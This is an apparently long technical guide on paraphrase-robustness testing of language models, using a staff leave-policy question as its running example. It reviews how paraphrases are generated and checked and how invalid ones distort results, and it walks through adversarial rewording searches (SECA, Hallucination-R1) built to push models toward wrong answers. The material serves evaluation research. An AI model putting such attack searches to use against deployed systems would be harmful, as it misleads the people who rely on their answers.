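AUGMENT takes its types of paraphrase from linguists' classifications and from earlier research on formality and dialect. The prompt for each type gives examples and forbids other edits. For example, the prompt for changing prepositions bans synonyms. GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.1 then writes up to five candidates in order of preference. Automatic checks test whether each candidate follows the instruction, keeps the meaning and sounds like something a person would write, and AUGMENT uses the first one that passes. The checks make more mistakes on some types than on others.

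If none passes, AUGMENT keeps the original sentence. A paraphrase test shouldn't copy this step, because it would compare the seed with itself and almost always record a pass. The types of change that language models most often fail to write would then seem the most harmless. It is better to leave the item out and report how often that happened.

If each change is labelled by type, a tester can report, for instance, that formal wording changes the conclusion more often than a new preposition does. A claim about a group of users needs more evidence, because a dialect rule from the research literature only approximates how that group writes to an employer. For example, the habitual "be" in African American English marks something that happens regularly. If a model added it to a question about this year's four days, the question could become one about the days given every year. Speakers of the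 dialect are best placed to notice such errors, and a sample of questions they wrote themselves would be even better evidence.

### Searching for the most damaging rewording

To find the worst case, a tester uses the system's answers to guide the rewording. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, did this with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. For each question $x_0$, they picked the wrong option $y^*$ that the tested model considered most likely and looked for the rewording $x$ that made it more likely still:

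$$\max_{x} \; \log P(y^* \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{SE}(x, x_0) = 1$$

$P$ is the probability that the tested model gives to an option, and $\mathrm{SE}$ equals 1 if a checking model finds the two questions equivalent. The coherence of the rewordings is left to the model that writes them. The search repeats four steps:

1. A small, cheap model proposes several rewordings of the current candidates.
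2. The program keeps those that make the wrong option more likely than the best rewording so far.
3. A stronger model compares each one with the original question. Each question must follow from the other, the rewording must add nothing and omit nothing essential, and the meaning and the correct answer must stay the same.
4. The most damaging rewordings become the candidates for the next round.

The search stops when the wrong option becomes likely enough or the rounds run out. Step 3 uses the original question every time because small changes in meaning could otherwise add up over the rounds. In one example, "What is the value of $p$ in $24 = 2p$?" becomes "If doubling the value of $p$ results in 24, what is $p$?"

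Liang and colleagues found that wordier rewordings with a more varied vocabulary hurt performance the most. In a plain-language account of the work, Liang writes that slightly longer or more detailed versions were often enough to hurt it. This calls for caution with policy questions, because added detail can easily introduce a new fact.

The search also tends to select rewordings that the checking model wrongly accepted as equivalent. If a rewording adds that the manager has agreed, and the checking model misses the addition, the system will rightly change its conclusion and the search will rank that rewording near the top. A person should therefore read the rewordings the search returns, which is feasible because there are few.

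SECA would need two changes before it could test policy answers without an answer key. The checking model would have to work without the correct answer to the original question, which it currently receives and which makes its task easier. The search would need a different score, because it currently uses the probability of a particular option and free-text answers have no options. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) solves the second problem by having a judge model score each open-ended answer for hallucination, which the search then maximises. A policy tester could have the judge score how far each conclusion departs from the answer to the seed question, so the scoring would not need a key either.

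In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write paraphrases that cause wrong answers, which avoids a new search for every question. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that receive a higher reward. In the first stage, the model was rewarded for paraphrases that kept the meaning and differed from its other attempts. In the second, it was rewarded only if the paraphrase also made a question-answering model give a wrong answer. In both stages, a paraphrase received no reward if a judge model decided that it changed the meaning.

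They then counted how often an originally correct answer became wrong, first with one paraphrase per question and then with five. On SimpleQuestions, a set of factual questions, one paraphrase caused an error for 9.9% of the questions that GPT-5 (since superseded) had answered correctly. With five paraphrases, at least one caused an error for 26.0%. If each paraphrase had an independent 9.9% chance of causing an error, that figure would have been about 41% ($1 - 0.901^5$), so the failures probably cluster on certain questions. The paraphrasing model had learned to cause errors, so neither figure is a typical rate.

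Taking the worst of several attempts makes any respondent look less reliable, including people. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added misleading sentences to paragraphs and tested people on them. People's scores fell by 13.1 points when the worst result from up to five versions of a paragraph was counted, but by only 3.4 points when one version was chosen at random. Jia and Liang point out that if five groups of people answered the same unaltered question, at least one group would probably make a mistake. A system's worst-of-five result should therefore be compared with the worst of its five answers to the unchanged seed question.

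One valid rewording that changes the conclusion proves that the system can be inconsistent, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the system is consistent, because another search might find one.

### Near-copies and selected failures

A paraphrase that differs from the seed question only by a comma will nearly always get the same conclusion. If a system changes its conclusion on 20% of substantial rewordings and 2% of near-copies, the measured rate will be 11% in a test with equal numbers of each.

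A model can also score well on keeping the meaning by writing near-copies. Yu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B kept the meaning in 98.7% of its paraphrases, but only 5% of them were highly varied by their measure. DeepSeek-V3 kept the meaning in 96.4% of its paraphrases, and 55% were highly varied.

The 80% overlap filter that Faghih and colleagues used divides the number of shared words by the length of the shorter question. The valid paraphrase of the leave question in the first section ("Four days of my annual leave are still unused...") shares 19 of the seed's 24 words, so it scores 0.79 and just passes. If the filter counted each distinct word once, the score would be 18 out of 22, or 0.82, and the filter would reject it. Most of the shared words state facts that a valid paraphrase has to keep. For policy questions, it makes more sense to exclude the stated facts and the policy's own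 terms and measure the overlap in the remaining words.

Near-copies can still reveal faults, as the second question mark did in 2018. A tester who cares about punctuation and typing errors can test and report on them separately.

Keeping only the paraphrases that already cause disagreement inflates the measured rate of disagreement. If 10 of 200 valid paraphrases change the conclusion, the rate is 5%, but in a test set made of those 10 it is 100%. Such a set is useful for checking whether a repair has worked, but it is unfair for comparing systems because it contains the known weaknesses of only one of them.

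Ribeiro et al., Liang et al. and Yu et al. made a milder selection, keeping only questions that the tested models had first answered correctly. This suits a study of how rewording makes correct answers wrong, but it can make the wording seem more harmful than it is. A system that answers any question correctly 80% of the time, purely at random, would still get 20% of the paraphrases wrong on the seeds it happened to get right, although the wording has no effect on it. The selection also leaves out wrong answers that a rewording would have corrected, and it means the percentage is calculated from fewer questions. GPT-5's 9.9% in the Hallucination-R1 experiment is only about 5% of all the SimpleQuestions items. To estimate a typical rate, a tester should keep all the seeds and all their valid paraphrases, including those that changed nothing.

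### Contrast questions

Paraphrases can reveal only one of the two opposite weaknesses that Jia and Liang distinguish. This is oversensitivity, where a system treats two texts with the same meaning as different. Paraphrases cannot reveal overstability, where a system treats two texts with different meanings as the same, so a system that gives the same answer to everything will pass whatever wordings are chosen. An overstable system confuses "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which look alike but report different events.

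To test for overstability, Jia and Liang added a sentence to each paragraph that resembled the question but didn't answer it. One paragraph said John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and they added that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a system that had correctly answered "John Elway" before the change answered "Jeff Dean" after it. Across 16 systems, the average score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 75% to 36%, counting the worst result from up to five added sentences. Those systems are long obsolete, but the same difficulty often arises in staff handbooks, where the rule on carrying over study leave may read almost exactly like the rule on annual leave.

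Contrast questions test for the same weakness by altering the question instead of the text. Gardner and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that experts make small changes of this kind to existing test items, usually so that the correct answer changes. They credit a system with a set only if it gets every item in it right. For the leave policy, a tester could write these:

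| Changed fact | Correct conclusion | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "By 31 December I will have been an employee for eight months" | No, the leave lapses | Ignoring the service requirement |
| Seven unused days | Yes for five days, if the line manager approves in writing before 31 December | Ignoring the five-day limit |
| "My line manager approved it in writing on 1 December" | Yes, with no further step | Repeating the condition regardless of the facts |

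The date in the eight-month question is necessary because an employee who has eight months of service in June will complete 12 months in October and may then qualify.

It also helps to include a question that changes a fact but not the correct conclusion, such as one with three years of service instead of two. This is neither a paraphrase nor a contrast question, but it shows whether the system reacts to the service requirement or to any change of number.

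Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *SCORE*, used both paraphrases and factual changes to test language models' advice on natural hazards. They generated 1,412 questions for professionals such as bridge inspectors and water engineers, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 answer them from retrieved research abstracts. They then paraphrased each question and, separately, changed its hazard, location or both. The models should give similar answers to the original question and its paraphrases, but a different answer when the hazard or location changes.

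Both models gave similar answers to the paraphrases, with average consistency scores between 0.86 and 0.89. When the hazard or place changed, Gemini's answers changed less than GPT-4o's, which Shomee and colleagues attribute to Gemini's more generic advice. A paraphrase test alone would have missed this difference. However, a lower similarity score shows that an answer changed, but not whether the change was correct. A system could replace "Miami" with "San Diego" throughout and leave the advice unchanged. Under the leave policy, the answers for two years and for eight months of service could share most of their words but still need opposite verdicts.

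For policy questions, the tester should write down the correct conclusion for the seed and for each contrast question. If the test only required the two conclusions to differ, a system would pass even if it refused the employee with two years of service and said yes to the one with eight months.

Contrast questions need paraphrases too. A system might apply the service requirement when the question opens with "I will have been an employee for eight months" and overlook it when the same fact comes at the end. If the tester uses the same few sentence patterns for the seed and the contrast question, each pattern appears once with two years and once with eight months. The conclusion should then change only with the length of service.

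## Checking that a reworded question adds no facts

Every rewording needs checking before the system answers it, including rewordings of contrast questions. No single check catches every kind of error, so it makes sense to run several:

1. List the stated facts, the thing asked and the presuppositions of both questions, and compare the lists line by line.
2. Have a program compare numbers, dates, names, negations, modals and the policy's defined terms.
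3. Use a trained classifier to test whether each question follows from the other.
4. Ask one or more judge models (language models that decide whether two questions mean the same).
5. Ask a person who knows the policy, and has not seen the system's answers, to confirm that the policy gives both questions the same conclusion.

### Lists and word comparisons

The list for the leave question is short:

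- Stated facts: the asker is an employee, has been one for two years, and has four unused days of annual leave.
- Asked: whether the asker can carry those days over to next year.
- Presupposed: next year has not started yet.

The tester lists the facts in the original question once, then lists the facts in each rewording. Comparing the lists line by line catches any fact that was added or dropped, even in a subordinate clause such as "now that my manager has agreed", and makes the rewording easy to repair.

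This check can fail when whoever lists the facts includes one that the question doesn't state. A person or a language model may well list "employee" as a stated fact in "I have worked here for two years", because it sounds like something an employee would say. It helps to list each rewording's facts without looking at the seed, and to copy out the words that support each entry, since no words in that example support "employee".

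For step 2, a short program extracts the listed kinds of words from both questions and reports any that appear in only one. It detects when "four" becomes "five", "annual leave" becomes "days off" or "can" becomes "entitled to". It misses facts expressed in ordinary words, such as "for when the baby arrives". It also doesn't check what each number refers to, so a rewording with four years of service and two unused days would pass. It can report harmless differences too, such as "24 months" in place of "two years" if it doesn't convert units. The tester should therefore look more closely at any reported difference rather than reject the rewording automatically.

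A popular shortcut is to compute a similarity score for the original and reworded questions. A model turns each question into a long list of numbers, so that questions with related meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The score depends strongly on subject matter. Adding "now that my manager has approved it" to the leave question introduces a new fact but keeps the subject and most of the words, so the score stays high, while a valid rewording in slang may score lower.

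*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* suggests that a high similarity score is weak evidence that two questions are equivalent. One of the study's attack methods swaps single words to push a system towards the reply "Unable to answer", and keeps only versions whose similarity to the original question is above a threshold. A judge model then compared the successful versions with the originals. At thresholds from 0.75 to 0.95, it rejected between 85% and 100% of them as not equivalent. At 0.99, it still rejected 60% for one tested system and 67% for another. Ordinary paraphrases would do better, because these came from a search for damaging ones. But the judge also accepted some versions that changed the meaning. In one published attack, a question about the total "number of shares" became a question about the total "number per share".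 The system replied that it couldn't answer from the passages, which was a reasonable reply to the changed question.

### Testing whether each question follows from the other

An entailment classifier takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. "Ann has some annual leave left" follows from "Ann has four days of annual leave left", but the reverse doesn't hold. The test has to run in both directions (bidirectional entailment) because an added fact usually makes entailment fail in only one direction.

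These classifiers learn mostly from statements, where the first entails the second if the second must be true whenever the first is. Entailment between questions depends on their complete answers and doesn't obey all the same laws. For example, *Questions and dependency in intuitionistic logic* (2017) points out that the law of double negation holds for statements but not for questions. A classifier will still produce a score for two questions, but the score is hard to interpret.

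One solution is to turn the questions into statements first. Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained a model to merge a question and its answer into one sentence, and used it to make over 500,000 entailment examples. A paraphrase checker has no answer yet, but for a yes/no question it can suppose that the answer is yes. The seed then becomes:

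> I have been an employee for two years, I have four unused days of annual leave, and I can carry them over to next year.

If a rewording adds that the line manager has approved, the statement made from it still implies the original statement. The rewording fails because the original doesn't imply the added fact. The facts in a policy question are usually statements already, so the tester can also compare them separately and convert only the question itself into a statement.

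Converting a question into a statement can introduce errors. Converting "Does the policy stop me from carrying them over?" with "yes" as the supposed answer produces a statement that contradicts the seed's, although the two questions are equivalent. Such a question needs "no" as its supposed answer. Conversion rules may also suit only one kind of text. *Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation* (2020) has rules for questions that people use to make a point, so "Why should we wait?" becomes "We should not wait". The same rule would wrongly turn an employee's sincere "Why can I carry over only five days?" into "I cannot carry over only five days".

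Even with perfect conversion, a classifier relies on how people ordinarily use words. It will probably label "I have worked here" and "I have been an employee" as following from each other, because in most texts they do. It may also label "I am entitled to carry them over" as following from "I can carry them over", although under the leave policy it does not.

### Judge models

A judge model can compare two questions without converting them, and a tester can tell it what counts as a difference. Faghih and colleagues began their check by asking GPT-4.1-mini whether each candidate had the same intent and meaning as the original, "without adding/removing constraints or changing sentiment". In the same prompt, they also asked whether the two questions carried the same assumptions and could be answered the same way. The model had to reply YES or NO.

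The candidates also had to pass bart-large-mnli, an entailment classifier from Facebook. For an original question $q_0$ and a candidate $q_i$, the requirement was

$$P(q_0 \Rightarrow q_i) \ge 0.75 \quad\text{and}\quad P(q_i \Rightarrow q_0) \ge 0.75$$

where $P$ is the classifier's estimate that the second question follows from the first. Faghih and colleagues describe no conversion into statements, so the classifier apparently compared the questions as they stood. Because a candidate had to pass both checks, their order affected only the cost.

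Five human annotators then judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of the pairs from TruthfulQA and 96.9% from SimpleQA, two sets of factual questions. Agreement was lower for mathematics, at 94.6% on MATH-500 and 92.4% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. This may be because a word problem contains several facts that a rewording can drop or alter. Policy questions resemble word problems in this way, so 92% is probably a better guide to them than 98%. Even 92% may be too high, since noticing that a policy question has changed can require knowledge of the rules. The percentages also appear to cover only paraphrases that had passed the checks. If so, they don't measure how many valid paraphrases the checks rejected.

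GPT-4.1-mini both wrote and judged the paraphrases, and a model that adds a fact when paraphrasing may also miss it when judging. On GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues tried requiring a second judge to agree. This reduced the average number of paraphrases per question from 8.44 to 7.30 when the second judge was GPT-5, and to 4.37 when it was GPT-5.4-mini. Agreement with the human annotators rose to about 97.7% under the stricter checking. The two extra judges evidently applied very different standards, so published paraphrase tests should name the judge model and include its prompt.

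A poorly written judge prompt can cause as much error as a weak judge model. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, the judge's instructions forbid irrelevant additions but allow new information if it is "important to the question and non-contradictory". That exception may be reasonable in a reading test, where a rewording might spell out something already in the passage. In a policy test, it allows the wrong additions, because the important facts are the ones a rule depends on, and a paraphrase must not add those. A judge following these instructions would reject "I work in the Leeds office", which has no bearing on carry-over. It could accept "my line manager approved it in writing last week", which is important and contradicts nothing, but changes the correct conclusion from "yes, if the line manager approves" to a plain "yes".

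Other instructions in the same prompt conflict with this exception. They require that each question entail the other, that the new question assume no additional knowledge, and that both have the same correct answer. Mutual entailment alone would rule out new facts, and the prompt doesn't make clear which instruction takes priority. The judge also can't verify that the correct answer is the same, because the prompt contains the two questions but not the passage that answers them. The study also instructed one of its rewriting models to try adding subtle contextual hints, which the exception gives the judge some reason to accept.

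In one published example of this risk, "Who are the competitors of Hercules Capital?" was reworded as "Which companies compete with Hercules Capital and belong to the same industry?" The company's annual report lists many kinds of competitor, including banks, private equity funds and venture capital funds, but the reworded question asks only for those in the same industry. The system replied that it couldn't answer from the passages. The study presents this as a successful attack, but the added restriction may partly explain the failure.

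A judge for policy questions needs the opposite instruction, for example:

> List every fact about the asker or the situation that one question states, implies or takes for granted and the other does not. If you list any, the questions are not equivalent, even if the fact seems relevant, harmless or obvious.

The list also gives the tester something to verify, which a bare YES does not.

It is less clear whether the judge should see the policy. The judge needs the policy's definitions to recognize that "employee" has a special meaning, but a judge that sees the current rules may accept an added fact because it doesn't change the answer. A reasonable compromise is to give the judge the defined terms but not the rules.

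### A person who knows the policy

A reviewer who knows the whole handbook can catch differences that depend on rules elsewhere in it, such as separate leave rules for contractors or new parents. For each remaining difference between the two questions, the reviewer only needs to check whether any rule treats the two askers differently, without working out the correct conclusion for every rewording. The reviewer shouldn't see the system's answers, because someone who knows that a rewording made the system contradict itself has a reason to look harder for a fault in that rewording.

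This step can't replace the lists. An employee with three years of service gets the same conclusion as one with two, so a reviewer who thinks only about the conclusion would accept the changed fact. An expert such as an HR officer who deals only with employees may also not notice that a question no longer says "employee". Adding a few deliberately faulty rewordings to the set shows how often reviewers miss such changes.

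Reviewers may also disagree because the policy is unclear. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues examined Ryanair's refund policy, which said that passengers might get a refund if their departure was delayed by at least five hours. It didn't say whether this included passengers who took the delayed flight. If a rewording adds "I didn't travel in the end", the added fact affects the answer only if the policy excludes those passengers. A tester who forbids all added facts can reject the rewording without deciding what the policy means.

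### Translating both questions into logic

A more exact check translates both questions into formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make formulas true. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver called Z3 to search for a case that makes one formula true and the other false. If Z3 returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), no such case exists and the formulas are equivalent.

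The stated facts of the leave question might become

$$F_1 = \text{employee} \;\land\; \text{months of service} = 24 \;\land\; \text{annual leave left} = 4$$

If a rewording adds the manager's written approval, its facts are $F_2 = F_1 \land \text{approved}$. The solver looks for a case that satisfies

$$\lnot (F_1 \leftrightarrow F_2)$$

The check finds an employee with 24 months of service, four days left and no approval. The tester can see from this case what the rewording added, which a similarity score can't show.

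Comparing what the questions ask takes an extra step, because a question has no truth value. In ten Cate and Shan's *Question Answering*, the solution is to imagine two situations. Write $p$ for a statement about one and $p'$ for the same statement about the other. Then

$$?p \models ?q \iff (p \leftrightarrow p') \models (q \leftrightarrow q')$$

The question $?p$ entails the question $?q$ if any two situations that agree on $p$ also agree on $q$. "Who is going to the party?" entails "Is John going to the party?", because if exactly the same people go to two parties, John goes to both or to neither. Two questions are equivalent if each entails the other. A question reversed to ask about not-$p$ instead of $p$ passes this test, because two situations that agree on $p$ also agree on not-$p$.

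The method also allows for background knowledge. "Who got invited?" and "Who is going?" are different questions, but they entail each other if it is common knowledge that everyone invited is going and nobody else is. In a policy test, suppose the solver receives the leave policy as background along with the employee's facts. Under that policy, someone with two years of service and four days left can carry them over if and only if the line manager approves in writing before 31 December, so the solver will classify "Can I carry my four days over?" as equivalent to "Will my line manager approve this in writing before 31 December?" To avoid this, the background should include definitions and conversions, such as 12 months to a year, but not the policy's rules.

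Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a tool built from similar parts, called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's policy. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, language models translate each question and answer into variables taken from the policy, and a solver tests the result against the policy's rules. In one example, a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks, "Can I take parental leave?" The question becomes two premises, that the employee is full-time and has 18 months of service. The answer "yes" becomes the claim that the employee is eligible.

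The tool checks answers, but one of its components could also compare questions. In that component, several language models independently translate the same text, and a solver tests whether their translations are equivalent. The share of models that agree is the confidence score. An and colleagues report that all three translations must agree by default. A tester could instead have the models translate a seed question and its rewording, then compare the two translations.

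The solver's reasoning is mathematically sound, so once the rules are right, errors mostly come from the translation, which drops anything without a matching variable. In an example from AWS, someone claims they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the tool might find the claim valid. The leave policy would have no variable for "for when the baby arrives" either, so the leave question would translate the same way with or without that phrase. The tool lists dropped content as untranslated premises, and a paraphrase checker should reject a rewording if an untranslated premise appears in only one of the questions. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which describes a system for translating rules into logic, also identifies a vocabulary gap as the main limitation in translating driving law.

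Using a single variable for two phrases can also remove a distinction that matters. If "can I" and "am I entitled to" both translate as "eligible for carry-over", the solver treats them as the same question. Similarly, a model may record that someone is an employee because they say they work there. Using three models gives little protection if all three make the same assumption.

The opposite error makes equivalent questions look different. If the vocabulary includes both "tenure in months" and "months of service", two translations of the same sentence may use different variables. AWS recommends removing near-duplicate variables and describing each remaining one in detail, including how to convert years into months. An and colleagues write that ambiguous pronouns and implied time limits can also cause mistranslations. AWS tells customers to test the translation with questions like those their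 users will ask.

Hou and colleagues tested how well five small language models translate statements into formulas, using FOLIO, a set of statements with reference translations. On the first attempt, the models produced a formula equivalent to the reference for between 4% and 43% of the statements. Extra training raised one model's score from 16% to 44%. Larger models should do better, but some sentences have no single correct translation. *NeuroSTAR* reports removing 48% of the examples in existing benchmarks after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies.

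An and colleagues tested the whole AWS tool on answers to the ConditionalQA questions about British public policies, some of which they had deliberately made wrong. When all three translations had to agree, the tool approved 10 of the 558 answers it should have rejected, compared with 27 when it used one translation. It also approved fewer correct answers, 169 of 1,131 compared with 317. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. An and colleagues' figure of over 99% is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. Only 42% of the decisions were right, although the tool was using automatically extracted rules that nobody had corrected.

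A paraphrase checker with the same strengths and weaknesses would rarely accept an invalid rewording, but it would reject most valid ones. It would probably reject the most unusual wordings first, and those are often the most useful in a test, so it is better to send uncertain cases to a person. *FOL-Proof* (2026) does something similar for translations into logic. It derives a sentence's permitted readings by fixed rules, uses a solver to compare the translation with them, and reports inconclusive results separately from translations that are not equivalent.

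### Four paraphrases of the leave question

Here are four candidate paraphrases of the leave question, each with a short name:

- **Stop me:** "I have been an employee for 24 months and have four unused days of annual leave. Does the policy stop me from carrying them over to next year?"
- **Approved:** "I have been an employee for two years. Now that my line manager has approved it in writing, can I carry my four unused days of annual leave over to next year?"
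- **Worked here:** "I have worked here for two years and have four unused days of annual leave. Can I carry them over to next year?"
- **Entitled:** "I have been an employee for two years and have four unused days of annual leave. Am I entitled to carry them over to next year?"

The table shows what each check should find. The entries for the classifier, the judge and the logic translation are predictions, because results vary between models.

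| Check | Stop me | Approved | Worked here | Entitled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists | Same facts, with the question reversed | Adds the approval | Loses "employee" | Asks about a right |
| 2. Word comparison | Flags "stop", and "24 months" unless it converts units | Flags "line manager" and "in writing" | Flags the missing "employee" | Flags "entitled" |
| 3. Classifier | Passes if "no" is used to make the statement | Fails, because the seed doesn't imply the approval | Probably passes | May pass |
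| 4. Judge model | Probably passes | Fails if the prompt forbids new facts, but may pass if it allows important ones | May pass | May pass |
| Logic translation | Equivalent | The solver finds a case without approval | Equivalent if the translator assumes an employee | Equivalent if "can" and "entitled" share a variable |
| 5. Person | Same conclusion | Now a plain "yes" | Depends on whether the asker is an employee | No right until the manager approves |
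| Decision | Keep | Reject | Reject | Reject |

A tester who used only a classifier and a judge model might keep both "Worked here" and "Entitled". The lists and the word comparison catch both with little compute, but the word comparison also flags "Stop me", which is valid.

Some rejected rewordings are easy to repair. "I have worked here as an employee for two years" restores the missing fact, but the new version has to go through all the checks again in case the repair changed something else. "Approved" can't become a paraphrase without losing its clause about the manager, but it makes a good contrast question whose correct conclusion is "yes, and you don't need to do anything else".

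## How unchecked paraphrases distort test results

Checking paraphrases takes time, and testers may be tempted to skip it when the rewordings read well. In 2018, automatic paraphrases rarely read well enough for that. *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of an automatic paraphraser on questions from Quizbowl, a trivia competition. The program rewrote sentences to fit a given grammatical pattern. Even when it rewrote only the shortest sentence of each question, it kept all the original information in just six of 200 sampled cases. It turned "name this elegy on the death of john keats composed by percy shelley" into "name was this elegy on the death of percy shelley", which is ungrammatical and makes Shelley, rather than Keats, the poet being mourned.

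Language models now write much better English, so their mistakes are harder to see.

### Fluent but not equivalent

Bentham and Srikumar (2026), in *InfiniteScienceGym*, had a program invent research projects, complete with folders of data files, and generate questions about the data from fixed templates. The templates state every condition exactly, so the program can compute the correct answer, but they sound stilted. Three language models therefore reworded the questions as a researcher might ask them. Bentham and Srikumar then compared the rewordings of 50 questions with the originals by hand:

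| Paraphrasing model | Equivalent | Unambiguous | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78% | 80% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 68% | 96% |

Gemma was the largest of the three models and did worst. With only 50 questions, the percentages are rough. The true figure could be anywhere from about 87% to 99% for GPT-OSS and from about 48% to 74% for Gemma.

One template question covers measurements in which oscillations took at most 269.3 seconds to die out. Qwen3 paraphrased this as cases where they "have not yet died out within 269.3 seconds", which appears to mean the opposite. Another question covers experiments at a pH of 4.0, 5.0 or 6.0. In Gemma's version, the acidity "ranged from 4.0 to 6.0", which would also include an experiment at 4.5. Both paraphrases read naturally, but a simple word comparison would have flagged the first for its added "not" and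 the second for its missing "5.0".

The answer key is still the one for the template question, so a model that correctly answers a changed question gets no credit. Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, answered 43.7% of the template questions correctly. It scored 41.9% on GPT-OSS's rewordings, 28.7% on Qwen3's and 27.8% on Gemma's. A tester who had used only Gemma would have reported that rewording lowers the model's accuracy by 16 points, while one who had used only GPT-OSS would have reported a drop of less than two.

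If invalid rewordings were spread evenly over the questions, and each turned a correct answer into a wrong one, Gemma's 38% would lower the score by $0.38 \times 43.7 = 16.6$ points. That is slightly more than the actual fall, so invalid rewordings could explain all of it. By the same calculation, Qwen3's 22% could explain at most 9.6 of the 15 points. Either the audit of 50 underestimated Qwen3's errors, or valid but harder wordings caused the rest of the fall. Bentham and Srikumar don't separate the two causes, but they advise treating results from the two weaker paraphrasers with caution.

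The rewordings also changed which model looked better. Opus 4.6 led GPT-OSS 20B by 14 points on the templates but trailed it by one point on Qwen3's rewordings. GPT-OSS scored 29.7% on both, so only Opus's score changed. A weaker model probably gets most of its correct answers on easy questions, such as whether the project has a README file, which are hard to reword wrongly. Opus had more correct answers to lose on questions with several conditions.

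### What automatic filters let through

An automatic filter helps less than its name suggests. Chataigner and colleagues had people annotate 4,452 paraphrases written with AUGMENT, their method of making one type of change at a time. These were rewordings of short scenes from a test of gender bias, not of questions. The annotators applied the same three tests as AUGMENT's automatic filters (instruction followed, meaning kept, natural wording), and Chataigner and colleagues compared the two sets of decisions:

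| Type of change | Precision: accepted paraphrases that people also approved | Recall: approved paraphrases that the filter accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Formal style | 93% | 90% |
| Prepositions | 89% | 91% |
| African American English | 83% | 76% |
| Synonyms | 67% | 91% |
| Active and passive voice | 43% | 72% |

The other 57% did not necessarily change the meaning. When asked to change a sentence's voice, the models often rearranged it without changing the voice, added synonyms or deleted content. A sentence left in the active voice doesn't follow the instruction, but it can still be a good paraphrase. Policy testers have to worry about the deletions because losing content can change the meaning.

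The annotators seldom agreed on synonyms, which weakens that figure in a different way. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two annotators reached only 0.23 for one paraphrasing model and 0.16 for the other. Most disagreements, across all types, were about whether a sentence sounded natural. The filters may also do worse on new text, because Chataigner and colleagues set their thresholds to fit these same annotations.

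Because the filters are more reliable for some types of change than others, their errors can be mistaken for effects of wording. In one of the largest effects in the study, one model's accuracy on abstract algebra fell by nearly 12% after changes of voice. The passive may confuse the model, but the filter was also least reliable for this type of change, so some of the algebra questions may have changed meaning.

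### One faulty template

A single bad rewording can distort many results if a test uses it repeatedly. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, report this problem in their own benchmark, which tests whether language models that grade other models' output give the same verdict when the instructions are reworded. In the first version, one template asked whether a response contained factual errors and told the model to answer NO if it was accurate, while elsewhere YES meant accurate. A model that followed both instructions correctly therefore gave opposite answers, which the benchmark recorded as a disagreement.

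This inflated the measured disagreement for every model. The pairs with the reversed template produced almost the same rate of disagreement for every model, so Bellibatlu and colleagues concluded that the rate came from the test. They withdrew the first version after review. It had two other defects. The test items were typed into the code, although the description said they came from existing benchmarks, and the correct candidate always came first in the comparison tasks, so a model that always chose "A" would look perfect.

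A uniform result across models is a useful warning that the paraphrases may be faulty, but its absence is little proof that they are sound. In InfiniteScienceGym, Gemma's rewordings lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16 points and GPT-OSS 20B's by only three, so this warning sign was missing.

The current version of JudgeSense has five templates for each task, which form ten pairs. Each template belongs to four of those pairs, so one faulty template would spoil about 40% of a task's comparisons. A policy tester who uses a handful of sentence patterns for hundreds of seeds runs the same risk. However, there are few patterns to check, and JudgeSense has only forty pairs in all.

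A program now confirms that both templates in a pair allow the same answers with the same meaning, use the vocabulary of their task, and aren't near-copies. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that this can't establish whether two instructions require the same judgement. No independent person or model has scored the forty pairs. Language models agreed unanimously in an earlier check, but they had consulted the program that generated the templates and its equivalence tests instead of judging the pairs as shown. Bellibatlu and colleagues call that check circular and don't rely on it.

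### How invalid paraphrases add up

Let $i$ be the share of paraphrases that are invalid, and $h$ the share of those on which the system rightly changes its conclusion. Let $v$ be the share of valid paraphrases on which it wrongly does so. The test then reports a failure rate of

$$r = (1 - i)\,v + i\,h$$

Suppose that 10% of the paraphrases are invalid, that the system rightly changes its conclusion on half of those, and that it wrongly changes its conclusion on 4% of the valid ones:

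$$r = 0.9 \times 0.04 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.086$$

In a set of 1,000 paraphrases, the test counts 86 failures, but 50 of those are reasonable answers to a different question. The reported failure rate of 8.6% is therefore more than twice the true rate.

With these paraphrases, a system that never contradicted itself would still show a 5% failure rate. A developer who halved the real rate from 4% to 2% would see the reported rate fall only from 8.6% to 6.8%, and might conclude that the repair had hardly worked.

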